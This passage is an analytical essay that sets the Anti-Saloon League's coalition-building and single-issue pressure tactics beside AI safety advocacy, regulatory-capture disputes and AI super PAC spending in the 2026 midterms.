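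Historians disagree about how closely the League was involved with the Klan. McGirr writes that Klansmen worked alongside the League and the WCTU, and that the refusal of both to condemn the violence "spoke volumes". Pegram (2008), in *Hoodwinked*, used the League's own correspondence and found that some League officials had informal ties with local Klans and that the League tolerated leaders who sympathised with them, but he found no extensive or lasting cooperation. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since an organisation can stay silent about violence without having planned it. The League was also short of money, with monthly receipts falling by more than $10,000 between 1923 and 1924, and it probably felt it couldn't turn away helpers.

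The League's design was weak here because it judged allies only by their position on liquor, so it had no rule for rejecting one that hated Catholics. There were Catholics it could have worked with instead. Priests had been giving the temperance pledge for decades, and Patrick Callahan, a Catholic businessman from Kentucky, defended the League against charges of bigotry. But William Anderson, who ran the League in New York, publicly attacked the Catholic Church in 1920, which must have made Callahan's defense harder.

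Most unions also opposed Prohibition. In June 1919 the American Federation of Labor's convention voted overwhelmingly to keep beer legal, and its president, Samuel Gompers, complained that the law would take away the worker's beer while the rich drank from well-stocked cellars. Prohibition threatened brewery workers' jobs too. *Moral Crusading Is No Substitute for Mass Working-Class Politics*, an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, traces the quarrel to the reformers' underlying assumption that the poor were poor because of their morals. That is a little unfair to Willard, who had come to doubt it, but it describes many of her successors.

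The drys' alliance with nativists began to hurt them in 1928, when the Democrats nominated Al Smith, a Catholic opponent of Prohibition, for president. McGirr explains that local bosses had until then delivered immigrants' votes to whichever party the bosses preferred. Anger at raids and at the Klan gave Polish, Italian and German neighbourhoods a common grievance, and they turned out for Smith in large numbers. Smith lost badly, but many of those voters stayed with the Democrats and four years later helped to elect Franklin Roosevelt and a Congress committed to repeal. Drys who had benefited from the nativists' help in 1917 could easily have concluded that the alliance had no drawbacks.

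### Reactionary crusade or movement for justice?

Two influential postwar scholars saw people like the nativists as the core of the movement. Richard Hofstadter called Prohibition a "pseudo-reform", and the sociologist Joseph Gusfield argued in *Symbolic Crusade* (1963) that native-born, middle-class Protestants used it to defend their social standing against newcomers. On this view, the law mattered mainly as a public statement about whose way of life was respectable.

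The political scientist Mark Lawrence Schrad rejects this in *Smashing the Liquor Machine* (2021). As First Things' *Prohibition Revisited* explains, Schrad blames Hofstadter and Gusfield for a culture-war story that hides what temperance campaigners wanted. He sees temperance as a worldwide movement against an industry that grew rich by getting poor people addicted. Publishers Weekly's *Smashing the Liquor Machine* lists some of the movement's champions, including Gandhi, Lenin, Atatürk and the Native American leader Black Hawk, and notes Schrad's evidence of links with abolition, workers' rights and universal suffrage. Christianity Today (2021) sums up the book as a story of struggle on behalf of the exploited. Schrad even defends Carrie Nation because she was fighting sellers rather than drinkers.

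American evidence supports part of this. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, thought slaveholders used drink to keep enslaved people docile, and Booker T. Washington later praised prohibition in the South for its effects on Black families. Patheos describes denominations that based their case against drinking on its social harm because they could find no Bible verse that forbade it. The Eighteenth Amendment also fits Schrad's account, because it restricted the trade and did not mention drinking.

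Reviewers have found Schrad's case less original and less clear-cut than he suggests. The Critic objects that almost every recent book on the subject already gives Progressives fair credit. Reason's *The Fuzzy Moral Line Between Drinkers and Bartenders* questions whether anyone can attack sellers without also coercing their customers. The international evidence is also limited, since Gandhi's reasons for opposing liquor in India do little to explain why a farmer in Indiana voted dry in 1917.

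The justice and nativist readings each fit part of the League's wide coalition, and the balance between them shifted over time. The justice reading fits many of the leaders, especially in Willard's day, and the nativist reading fits much of the support the League gathered after 1900. The nativist reading also fits how Prohibition was enforced. Garb, following McGirr, describes Mexican immigrants, Black Americans and poor whites going to prison for bootlegging while wealthy New Yorkers drank at the Cotton Club.

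### Why the liquor trade failed to unite

The drys were also lucky in their opponents. Brewers and distillers together formed one of the country's largest industries, but they distrusted each other. Brewers advertised beer as a wholesome, moderate drink and blamed whiskey for the trade's bad name. Distillers answered that brewers owned or financed most of the saloons. Both were right, and each side had some reason to hope the law would ruin only the other.

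The 1917 ban on distilling grain left the decision on beer to the president, which must have encouraged the brewers. The following year they were still telling the public that beer belonged with light wines and soft drinks. The Volstead Act then banned beer along with wine and spirits.

The brewers also hurt their own cause by secretly paying for campaigns against women's suffrage and subsidising the National German-American Alliance, a cultural federation that defended beer. Once the United States was at war with Germany, a Senate investigation made these payments look close to treason. Drinkers had no large organisation until after Congress sent the amendment to the states.

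The AI industry has a similar split. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for binding rules on the most advanced models, while the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have paid for campaigns against such rules. Advocates benefit when a company confirms that its industry's product is dangerous. But the brewers' experience suggests that this is risky for Anthropic. If it helps convince the public that advanced AI is dangerous, the public may not exempt Anthropic's own models, however carefully it builds them.

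### What Baptists and bootleggers gain

Bruce Yandle set out his theory of Baptists and bootleggers in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. He began his career believing that regulators imposed wasteful rules because they understood too little economics. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he describes how he gave up this belief when he went to work in government. Many regulators knew plenty of economics, and some of the companies he had expected to welcome deregulation feared it.

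His example was a law that closes bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong. Bootleggers support it because their legal competitors have to shut for a day. Each group supplies what the other lacks. The economist Dwight Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, doubts that the bootleggers' financial interest alone could have produced the law, because a politician can't defend a rule by saying that it helps criminals. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public. Regulators like the rule too, because they can easily check whether a shop is closed. The two groups don't need to meet or approve of each other. Once the law passes, both resist repeal, so reform is difficult even when the law does little good.

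The model describes local liquor laws well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Happy Birthday to Economist Bruce Yandle* traces it to the restrictions, including Sunday closing, that many states and towns kept after national repeal. Yandle grew up in Georgia, where people took it for granted that moonshiners backed the churches. Legal businesses can also fill the bootlegger's role. In 2014, liquor shops near dry counties in Arkansas helped fund the campaign that defeated a proposal to allow alcohol sales statewide.

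Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory is much less convincing as an explanation of the Eighteenth Amendment. Illegal selling was a small trade before 1920, and the Anti-Saloon League's money came from churchgoers and industrialists. Some businesses did stand to gain, such as the Welch family's grape juice company, but the Welches were devout Methodists who had gone into juice because they disapproved of wine, so they had both moral and commercial motives. Yandle's original article says very little about national Prohibition. A former colleague who reread it decades later was surprised by how little history it contained, and recalled that economists used to worry that the argument was "too neat and settled".

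National Prohibition made bootleggers far richer and gave them good reason to want the law to last, yet it lasted only fourteen years. Bootleggers could bribe policemen, but they could hardly testify before Congress or run advertisements in favour of the ban. AI companies can do both because they are legal businesses, so the "bootleggers and Baptists" model may fit them better than it fitted the bootleggers.

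### The charge of regulatory capture

Andreessen applied the model to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect a small cartel of AI suppliers from start-ups and open-source competitors. He expected them to get their way and leave the sincere Baptists wondering what had gone wrong. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, directed the accusation at Anthropic in October 2025, saying it was pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

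The free-market R Street Institute makes a more careful version of this argument, which does not depend on anyone lying. It accepts that most safety advocates are sincere, but argues that their warnings make lawmakers more willing to regulate a technology that few of them understand. Lawmakers then turn to the large companies for advice, and those companies can shape the details, such as the legal definition of a developer, so that compliance costs fall more heavily on smaller rivals. R Street thinks the companies have a motive, because competition is fierce. Five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. This shows why a company might want protection, but not that any company has obtained it.

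Amodei answered the charge in August 2026, after Sacks had repeated it on a podcast. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange. Amodei said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies, including itself, and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it supports exempt companies whose revenue or training spending falls below a threshold. Sacks replied that a new agency would work like the Department of Motor Vehicles, the American licensing office known for long queues, with models waiting for approval while China pressed on.

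Whether the charge holds depends on the rule. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so if it favors anyone, it favors start-ups. The burden on large companies is also light, since the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026. Supporting a rule like that is not much of a sacrifice, and the rule can't do much to crush rivals.

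Licensing would be more open to capture, since a company with hundreds of lawyers can wait in Sacks's queue more easily than one with six employees. A pause might help whoever was ahead when it began. It is much harder to see who would profit from a permanent ban on superintelligence, since the leading companies are racing to build it.

The companies are also hurt in ways that Andreessen's story leaves out. Baker, another investor in the August argument, blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and its data centres, and Anthropic needs data centres as much as its competitors do. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to one of Anthropic's models, a step a government may take once it believes a model is dangerous. And if safety rules mainly protected incumbents, Brockman, whose company is one of the largest, would probably be spending money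 to support them, not to oppose them.

Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is too favorable to regulation, because opening a restaurant doesn't require billions of dollars of chips. Amodei concedes that the cost of computing tends to concentrate power in AI even without rules. Advocates could protect themselves by checking each draft for clauses that favor only large companies, which the Baptists in the model neglect to do. They should also be open about their funding, because critics will assume the worst if an opponent is the one to reveal a large gift. Anthropic, for example, has given $40 million to a political group that campaigns for AI safety.

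### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht thinks the danger lies in the popular allies. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025, he argued that funders should avoid building a mass movement altogether.

Leicht argues that most people who want AI regulated came to that view through worries about jobs, the environment, inequality or what phones have done to their children, not through arguments about losing control of superintelligence. A movement large enough to matter would have to recruit them on those terms. Because these causes are easier to explain and more popular than the organisers' own, they would eventually take over the movement.

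The policies that safety experts want also keep changing. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at the level of GPT-4, that year's leading model, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025, and members who had marched for it would have seen any revision as a betrayal. Leicht contrasts this with Britain's campaign to leave the European Union, which held together a very mixed coalition because its single demand never changed.

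Members of an AI safety coalition also can't tell whether they are winning. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits to car design and still judge their progress, because everyone agrees to count deaths, whereas nobody can know whether an AI law has prevented extinction. Some apparent victories may even be harmful, such as a company deciding not to release a dangerous model but still using it internally, where outsiders can't examine it.

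Leicht's last worry is astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht believes this was because senators took the public's anger to be real. If safety funders had organised the angry callers, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed them all, and might in future dismiss people whom nobody had organised. Politicians care about 5,000 activists only as a sample of a larger public, and a paid-for sample is no evidence of what that public thinks.

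The temperance record supports some of this. The League's demand hardly changed in twenty-five years, and anyone could easily track its progress on a map of dry counties. AI safety has neither a stable demand nor such a clear measure of progress. The League also shows what Leicht means about getting stuck. By the 1920s it had trained its supporters to see any legal drink as a defeat, so they found it very hard to accept a compromise on beer that might have saved the rest of the law.

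Leicht prefers separate, narrow organisations that can each honestly represent a particular group of people. The model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Willard had one organisation with many causes, and the League had many kinds of ally behind one demand. Leicht would instead have many organisations, each with its own demand, and let them work together on particular bills.

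### The case for a broad coalition

Leicht's best example can also support the opposite conclusion, because something that looks a lot like a broad movement had already won. The 99–1 vote came after Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left ended up on the same side as Steve Bannon, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul on the right.

Opposition to AI has grown since. *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*, a 2026 *New York Times* report carried by the *Miami Herald*, describes people with no history in politics who have joined it. Michael Grayston, an evangelical pastor in Austin, began preaching about AI after a friend's relationship with an AI companion nearly ended a marriage. Bart and Amy Snyder, farmers in Indiana and Trump supporters, fought county officials over a data centre 300 yards from their home. "Now, I don't care what affiliation you are," Bart Snyder said.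 In Boise, Idaho, a teacher and her husband, a musician angry about copyright, founded a branch of PauseAI. The organisation had 30 active city groups, up from five in 2025.

Leicht predicted these mixed motives, but they have not so far stopped people from cooperating. The Boise couple joined because of copyright and are now collecting signatures to slow AI down. Leicht was right about astroturfing, though. Amy Kremer, formerly a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of the Obama years, chairs Humans First, a conservative group that the Center for AI Safety spun off. TheNote's *AI scrambles the political map* mentions accusations that the group is a front, and a source familiar with the administration told Axios for its 2026 article of the same name that nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. The accusation has not visibly damaged the wider backlash,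 and voters who live next to a proposed data centre know that their objections are their own.

The blog post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) adds that advocates worry too much about partisan allies. When a cause is already popular, a politician who adopts it benefits without hurting the cause. Right-wing users applauded Sanders's criticism of surveillance cameras even as they insisted they couldn't stand him. President Trump backed down over tariffs under fierce partisan attack because the tariffs were unpopular. These examples are persuasive for popular causes, including aggressive regulation of AI companies. They are weaker evidence about a ban or a treaty, which voters have hardly considered and could still come to see as one party's cause.

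The drys' experience suggests that advocates should also ask whom their allies hate. At a conference of national conservatives in 2025, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for a holy war on AI developers as traitors to the nation and the faith. If advocates welcome such a speaker because he supports their bill, other people will judge them by his speeches, as the Anti-Saloon League found with its own allies.

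### Six factions

In *The AI factions*, a guide updated three days after the November midterm elections, Kate Gage (2026) of the Higher Ground Institute counts six groups that now compete over AI policy.

| Faction | Main belief or aim | Common ground and conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | AI will bring abundance; one federal law should override the states | Has access to the White House; at odds with populists of both parties |
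| AI Safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic, so leading companies need binding rules | Backs candidates in both parties; competes with AI Ethics for regulators' attention |
| AI Ethics | AI systems discriminate and entrench bias | Influential, but spends nothing on elections |
| AI Populists | The problem is who controls AI | Side with MAGA Populists against data centres and federal preemption |
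| MAGA Populists | Big Tech threatens children and communities | Side with AI Populists on the same fights, against their own party's donors |
| Pragmatists | Workable legislation | Shape the text of bills, not campaigns |

These groups can use the same word to mean different things. An earlier edition, Gage's *The AI Factions*, explains that "safety" means preventing extinction to the AI Safety faction, preventing discrimination to AI Ethics, and protecting children to MAGA Populists, while the Tech Right considers it a euphemism for regulatory capture. A bill could satisfy three of these groups without addressing superintelligence.

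The alliance against preemption, a federal law that overrides state ones, has already beaten a well-funded opponent. Opposition to data centres is just as broad, and won nearly every local ballot measure on the subject in November. But both alliances exist to stop something, and the allies who stopped a moratorium on state laws did not have to agree on which of those laws were good.

Allies disagree as soon as they have to choose a remedy. Construction workers resist a moratorium on data centres because they want the jobs. Unions of teachers and professors give money to the AI Populists, while actors and screenwriters are fighting over consent and pay. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has no single position. Parents' and children's groups agree that companies should answer for harming minors. Some, including Fairplay and Encode, want companies to check users' ages, but digital-rights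 groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation reply that this would require identity checks across the whole internet.

Religious conservatives also create a division within the governing party. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies said Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers and child-safety campaigners on AI rather than to Sacks. AI safety groups have courted the same voters, though most of the Republicans they backed in November lost in a strongly Democratic year.

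AI safety advocates are also divided over allies. Yudkowsky's circle wants to shut down advanced AI development, while Anthropic and many of the field's funders want to make it safer. Gage reports that some regard Anthropic as hypocritical and others as the best hope. No organisation has yet found a demand that all these groups would accept and that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Greg Casar, who leads the progressives in the House, is starting with surveillance, where left-wing Democrats and libertarian Republicans have worked together before.

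## Single-issue voting as leverage

The Anti-Saloon League held its mismatched allies together by asking each of them for one small thing, a vote at the next election against any politician who had sided with the saloons. Political scientists call this method "pressure politics". The League rewarded or punished candidates of either party based only on their position on alcohol, so a minority of voters could sway legislators who did not care about temperance. AI companies and AI safety groups are now trying something similar, mostly through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

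### How the League built a threat

Wayne Wheeler, the lawyer who did most to perfect the method, grew up on an Ohio farm, where a drunken hired hand accidentally stabbed him with a hayfork, a story he told audiences for the rest of his life. The League hired him as an organiser when he left Oberlin College in 1894, and by 1904 he was running its Ohio branch. He told the journalist Lincoln Steffens, "I do it the way the bosses do it, with minorities." A city boss could decide an election by delivering a few thousand reliable votes, and Wheeler meant to do the same with churchgoers.

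The pledge cards that Anti-Saloon League speakers passed round on Sundays collected names and addresses as well as money, so a state office could write to its supporters in the last days of a campaign. A legislator might doubt that people who signed a petition would vote on the issue, but it was harder to dismiss an organisation that could write to supporters in his own district, many of whom went to church with his friends.

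Before each election the League sent candidates a written question, usually whether they would vote for a particular bill, and printed their answers. It gave more weight to how a candidate had already voted, and would generally support an incumbent with a dry record over a challenger who was a sincere teetotaller. This made the League's promise of support credible, because a legislator who voted its way could expect its support in the next election. The League did not object to Warren Harding, the future president, who enjoyed whiskey but voted in the Senate for the Eighteenth Amendment.

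The League opened its own printing works in Westerville, Ohio, in 1909, and at its height the plant sent out about forty tons of material a month. Much of this was general propaganda, but the presses also let the League publicize a legislator's voting record before he could explain it.

Wheeler told Steffens that candidates would promise to support the League's bills and then break their word, and that the League would defeat them the next time. Daniel Okrent writes in *Last Call* (2010), a history of Prohibition, that by 1903 the Ohio League had targeted seventy sitting legislators and beaten them all. That record deserves some suspicion, since the League chose its own targets and could have picked legislators who were already in trouble.

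### The defeat of Myron Herrick

Myron Herrick, a Republican banker from Cleveland, was a much harder target. He had won the governorship of Ohio in 1903 by almost 114,000 votes. The following year the League backed a bill to let residential districts in cities vote on closing their saloons. Herrick signed it only after insisting on changes that weakened it. Many lobbies would have accepted the compromise, but the League decided to make an example of him.

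The Democrats nominated John Pattison, an insurance executive who favoured temperance. Most of the League's supporters in Ohio were Republicans, as Wheeler was, so they would have to desert their party to vote for him. Okrent describes more than 300 rallies against Herrick. Shortly before the election, Wheeler got hold of a confidential letter in which the brewers' association asked its members to help Herrick quietly. He had it photographed and sent thousands of copies to churches in time for the last Sunday before the vote.

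In November 1905 Pattison beat Herrick by about 43,000 votes. The other Republicans on the state ticket won, so something about Herrick in particular must have cost him the election. The League opposed him, but reformers also linked him to George Cox, the Republican boss of Cincinnati, whom William Howard Taft, then secretary of war, had denounced in a speech that October. Some of the Republicans who deserted Herrick were probably voting against Cox.

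Ohio's politicians acted before historians had separated these causes. Pattison, the Democrat the League had helped elect, died in 1906 after a few months in office, and the Republican lieutenant governor, Andrew Harris, took over. In 1908 Harris signed a stronger law that let whole counties vote themselves dry, so the League got a better bill from the party it had helped defeat.

### The arithmetic of a switching bloc

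The League had leverage because a small bloc of voters could decide a close election by switching sides. Suppose two candidates share all the votes and the leader is ahead by *m* percentage points. Each voter who switches from the leader to the trailing candidate closes the gap by two votes. If *s* per cent of all voters switch, the new margin is *m* − 2*s*, so the trailing candidate wins once *s* is greater than *m*/2.

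In a 52 to 48 race, a bloc of more than 2% of voters can decide the result by switching sides. If 5% switch from the leader, the result becomes 47 to 53. The table shows how quickly the bloc loses this advantage when its members are less committed than they seem or when others organise against it.

| Starting from 52–48 | Result | Does the leader survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A bloc of 5% switches | 47–53 | No |
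| The same 5% stay at home | 47–48 | No, but only just |
| A bloc of 3% stays at home | 49–48 | Yes |
| A bloc of 5% switches, and an opposing 4% switches the other way | 51–49 | Yes |
| A bloc of 5%, of whom 3.5% already backed the trailing candidate, votes together | 50.5–49.5 | Yes |

A voter who abandons the leading candidate to stay home or vote for a third party takes away one vote but adds none to the rival's total. This was the weakness of the Prohibition Party, which ran its own candidates from the 1870s and never won much more than 2% of the presidential vote. Its voters could have decided many close races if they had been willing to switch between the two main parties.

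The calculation also explains why safe seats are hard to threaten. At 60 to 40, the bloc has to exceed 10% of all voters to change the result. Primaries, in which a party's voters choose its candidate, are more promising because fewer people take part. Five thousand determined voters make up 5% of an electorate of 100,000 but 20% of a primary with 25,000 voters. Many states introduced primaries in the early twentieth century, which gave the League a way to put pressure on politicians whose seats were safe in the general election.

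Herrick would have won if about 21,500 voters, a little over 2% of those who took part, had switched sides. The League didn't have to repeat this everywhere, because legislators cannot see who voted for them or why. An organisation that has visibly beaten one governor can therefore frighten many legislators whose races it could never have swung. The same uncertainty lets a lobby exaggerate its strength, as long as nobody tests it.

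### Did the League change how legislators voted?

The political scientist Peter Odegard wrote the first full academic study of the League, *Pressure Politics* (1928), while Prohibition was still in force. It describes in detail how the League raised money, used the churches, produced propaganda and dealt with politicians. Odegard could not show how the same legislators would have voted without pressure from the League. Much of his information also came from the League, which had good reason to want to seem powerful.

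In *Organized for Prohibition* (1985), the historian K. Austin Kerr argued that the Anti-Saloon League succeeded because its leaders modelled it on a modern business, with paid staff, specialised departments and a regular income. Earlier temperance societies had depended on waves of enthusiasm, but the League was still there when the enthusiasm passed and the legislature met again. Kerr's argument explains the League's survival better than it explains any particular vote in Congress, but survival mattered to its leverage, because legislators had less reason to heed a threat about the next election if the organisation might be gone by then.

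*Policy Consequences of Civil Society* (Resch and Schneer, 2022), a more recent working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School, has a proper comparison, although it measures the League's opponents instead of the League. It examines two almost identical proposals for national prohibition. In 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for Richmond Hobson's amendment, far short of the two-thirds it needed. In December 1917 the House passed what became the Eighteenth Amendment by 282 to 128. Between the two votes the United States had gone to war with Germany, and German-Americans, whose social life centred on beer, had come under heavy suspicion.

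The researchers measured how well organised German-Americans were in each congressional district. They used directories that listed more than 4,000 clubs in 1914, including singing societies, gymnastics clubs and leagues for the card game Skat. They combined these with counts of German-language newspapers and of petitions from German-American groups to Congress into one index. Then they looked at whether representatives were more likely to switch to the dry side where this network had shrunk most. They also compared the change in votes between districts where German-American groups had been strong before the war and those where they had been weak.

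Resch and Schneer estimate that anti-German feeling and suppression moved between 11 and 30 votes from no to yes. On the official count, the amendment needed 274 of the 410 votes cast and would have failed if nine yes votes had switched to no. Even a shift of 11 votes, their lowest estimate, would therefore have been enough to decide the result.

The effect was largest in districts with moderately large German-American populations. Where German-Americans dominated a district, its representative would vote wet whether or not the clubs were active, and where there were few, the representative could ignore them. The clubs mattered to representatives who could go either way, as the bloc arithmetic would predict. The League therefore won partly because the war had silenced voters who used to offset its own.

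The estimate is uncertain for two reasons. First, a congressman with many German constituents may have voted dry in 1917 to prove his own loyalty, even if every singing society in his district was still meeting. The range of 11 to 30 covers both this pressure and the war's effect on the clubs. Second, the latest club directory dates from 1922, two years after Prohibition began, so some clubs may have closed because they could no longer sell beer rather than because of the war.

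Michael Olson and James Snyder (2021), whose work Resch and Schneer discuss, support a simpler explanation. They compared state legislators' votes on prohibition with referendum results in the legislators' districts and found that the two matched closely in both the North and the one-party South. If so, many legislators voted dry because their constituents were dry, and the League was partly taking credit for public opinion. Both findings can be true. Organised pressure could still have decided the votes of legislators from the few districts without a clear majority, and a few votes can be enough when an amendment is just short of two-thirds.

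### Where the method failed

William Anderson, later the League's leader in New York, ran its Maryland branch from 1907 to 1914. He used the methods that had worked elsewhere but repeatedly failed to get a general local option law through the legislature.

Baltimore, with about two-fifths of Maryland's people, had large Catholic and German communities that could outvote the drys. Many rural counties had already closed their saloons, so a rural legislator who opposed the League's bill took nothing away from his own voters. Party loyalty was also stronger than in Ohio. The state's Democrats were campaigning to take the vote away from Black men, most of whom voted Republican, and a white Democrat who supported that campaign was unlikely to help elect a Republican over a saloon bill. The League may have had many supporters in such places, but those who wouldn't vote for the other party gave it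 no leverage.

The liquor trade could also try to defeat politicians who opposed it. Ohio's Republicans had already lost one governor for being too wet. In 1908, Governor Andrew Harris ran with the drys behind him, months after signing the county option law. Liquor interests worked against him, and he lost to the Democrat Judson Harmon by about 19,000 votes, although Taft carried the state for the Republicans in the presidential election on the same day.

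Pressure produces votes without agreement, which is a deeper problem for anyone who wants a policy to last. A legislator who had voted dry out of fear of the League had no reason to defend the law once he feared wet voters more. Wheeler thought this hardly mattered as long as the League stayed strong, and he made it less willing to bargain as its power grew. By the time he retired in 1927, members of Congress were openly questioning the League's finances.

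### AI money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs did most of the AI industry's spending on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Public First, to which Anthropic gave $40 million, wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million in all across 68 House and Senate seats.

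More than a quarter of that went to a single primary. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million on the other side. In June Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future had removed its target, but it gained less than the League had by defeating Herrick. The League replaced a lukewarm governor with a friendlier one, whereas Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a halt to new data centres. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth organisation Encode AI, pointed out that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began. Bores said the money had raised the profile of AI as an issue. Both men have an interest in seeing the campaign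 as a failure, and it may still have worked as a warning. A legislator in another state who reads about $8 million in hostile advertising might decide not to introduce an AI bill, and nobody would know.

Public First's defeat is at least as awkward for safety advocates, who outspent the industry by nearly two to one to support a candidate with a strong record. Voters who wanted AI regulated could have voted for either candidate.

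Both camps suffered further losses in the general election. The table lists some of the races described by Stan and by White (2026) in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Guardrails Alliance, which appears in one of them, describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Over $4 million from Leading the Future's network for the Republican Darline Graham | Graham lost |
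| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for the Republican Laurie Buckhout in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her in November | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against the Republican Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for the Republican Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques won the nomination, then lost |
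| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for the Republican Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

Trackers give different sums for Graham, with nearly $4.1 million in White and $4.8 million in Stan. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, ran advertisements calling Graham "Data Center Darline", and support from the AI industry may have made the nickname stick.

White found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. This widely quoted total doesn't show how well AI money alone worked, because it combines two industries, and the largest item by far was the $64 million that crypto groups spent in Ohio trying to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown.

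### Rewarding friends or punishing enemies

The League was able to do both because votes cost it very little. Super PACs have to choose where to spend their money. Both AI networks run one arm for each party, which gives them friends whoever wins, and Leading the Future spent most of its general election budget of about $10 million on safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal spending records shortly before the vote and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

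Donating to safe candidates buys goodwill and raises the donor's success rate, but it doesn't make legislators fear the donor. White's longer account, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), breaks down the 92% success rate that the crypto network Fairshake advertised. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Wheeler's seventy beaten legislators may also include some who would have lost anyway, but the League was known for beating people who might otherwise have won.

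Punishment frightens more people, but if the target survives, everyone can see that it failed. The League faced this risk only occasionally. White argues that crypto's influence in Congress rested on lawmakers' fear of its money, and that Brown's victory has reduced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Secrecy adds another risk. Sledge reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Wheeler's photograph of the brewers' letter did more damage than an open endorsement would have, and campaigners on either side of the AI debate should expect someone to look for similar evidence of hidden backing.

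The larger difference between safety advocates and the League is what they can offer a politician. Public First can pay for advertisements, while the League could point to particular people who would vote as it asked. *Newsweek* has built a scorecard, similar to the League's published records, that rates every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster. But a scorecard threatens a politician only if enough voters in a close district are prepared to act on it.

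### Did AI decide anyone's vote?

Polls seem to give very different estimates of how much AI influenced votes. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. Yet Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* event that AI was "the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

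Most of the gap comes from how the questions were asked. NBC's respondents could call as many issues important as they liked, and 90% chose government corruption, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement, all well ahead of AI. The Cygnal figure comes from ranking issues against one another. A voter who was angry about food prices and also disliked a nearby data centre would count towards NBC's 56%, but would choose prices when asked what drove their vote. The two figures also cover slightly different subjects, since many people who oppose a data centre are thinking about their electricity bill.

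Question wording has a large effect even within one survey. In a poll that OpenAI paid for, the polling firm TrueDot.ai split its respondents at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centres had influenced their vote. Lundry (2026) reasonably concludes in *Data Center Doldrums* that many people will give an issue some credit if a question assumes that it mattered. OpenAI would presumably welcome a low number, but the random split makes the comparison between the two halves hard to fault.

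In the same survey, 3% of voters named data centres as their most important issue. NBC had also found 3% before the election, when it asked about the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counters that this is a lot for an issue that hardly anyone would have named in 2024. It can also be a lot for a pressure group, because if all of those voters had switched sides, they could have overturned a margin of almost 6 points. But many of them would have supported the winning side anyway. If half had switched, they could have decided only races closer than 3 points, or 1 point using Cygnal's figure of 1%.

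None of these polls measures how many people changed their vote, which is the number that matters. The best evidence suggests that few did. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes exit polls in which most Republicans, like many Democrats, opposed having a new data centre in their area, but the Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party. The League had the same problem in Maryland.

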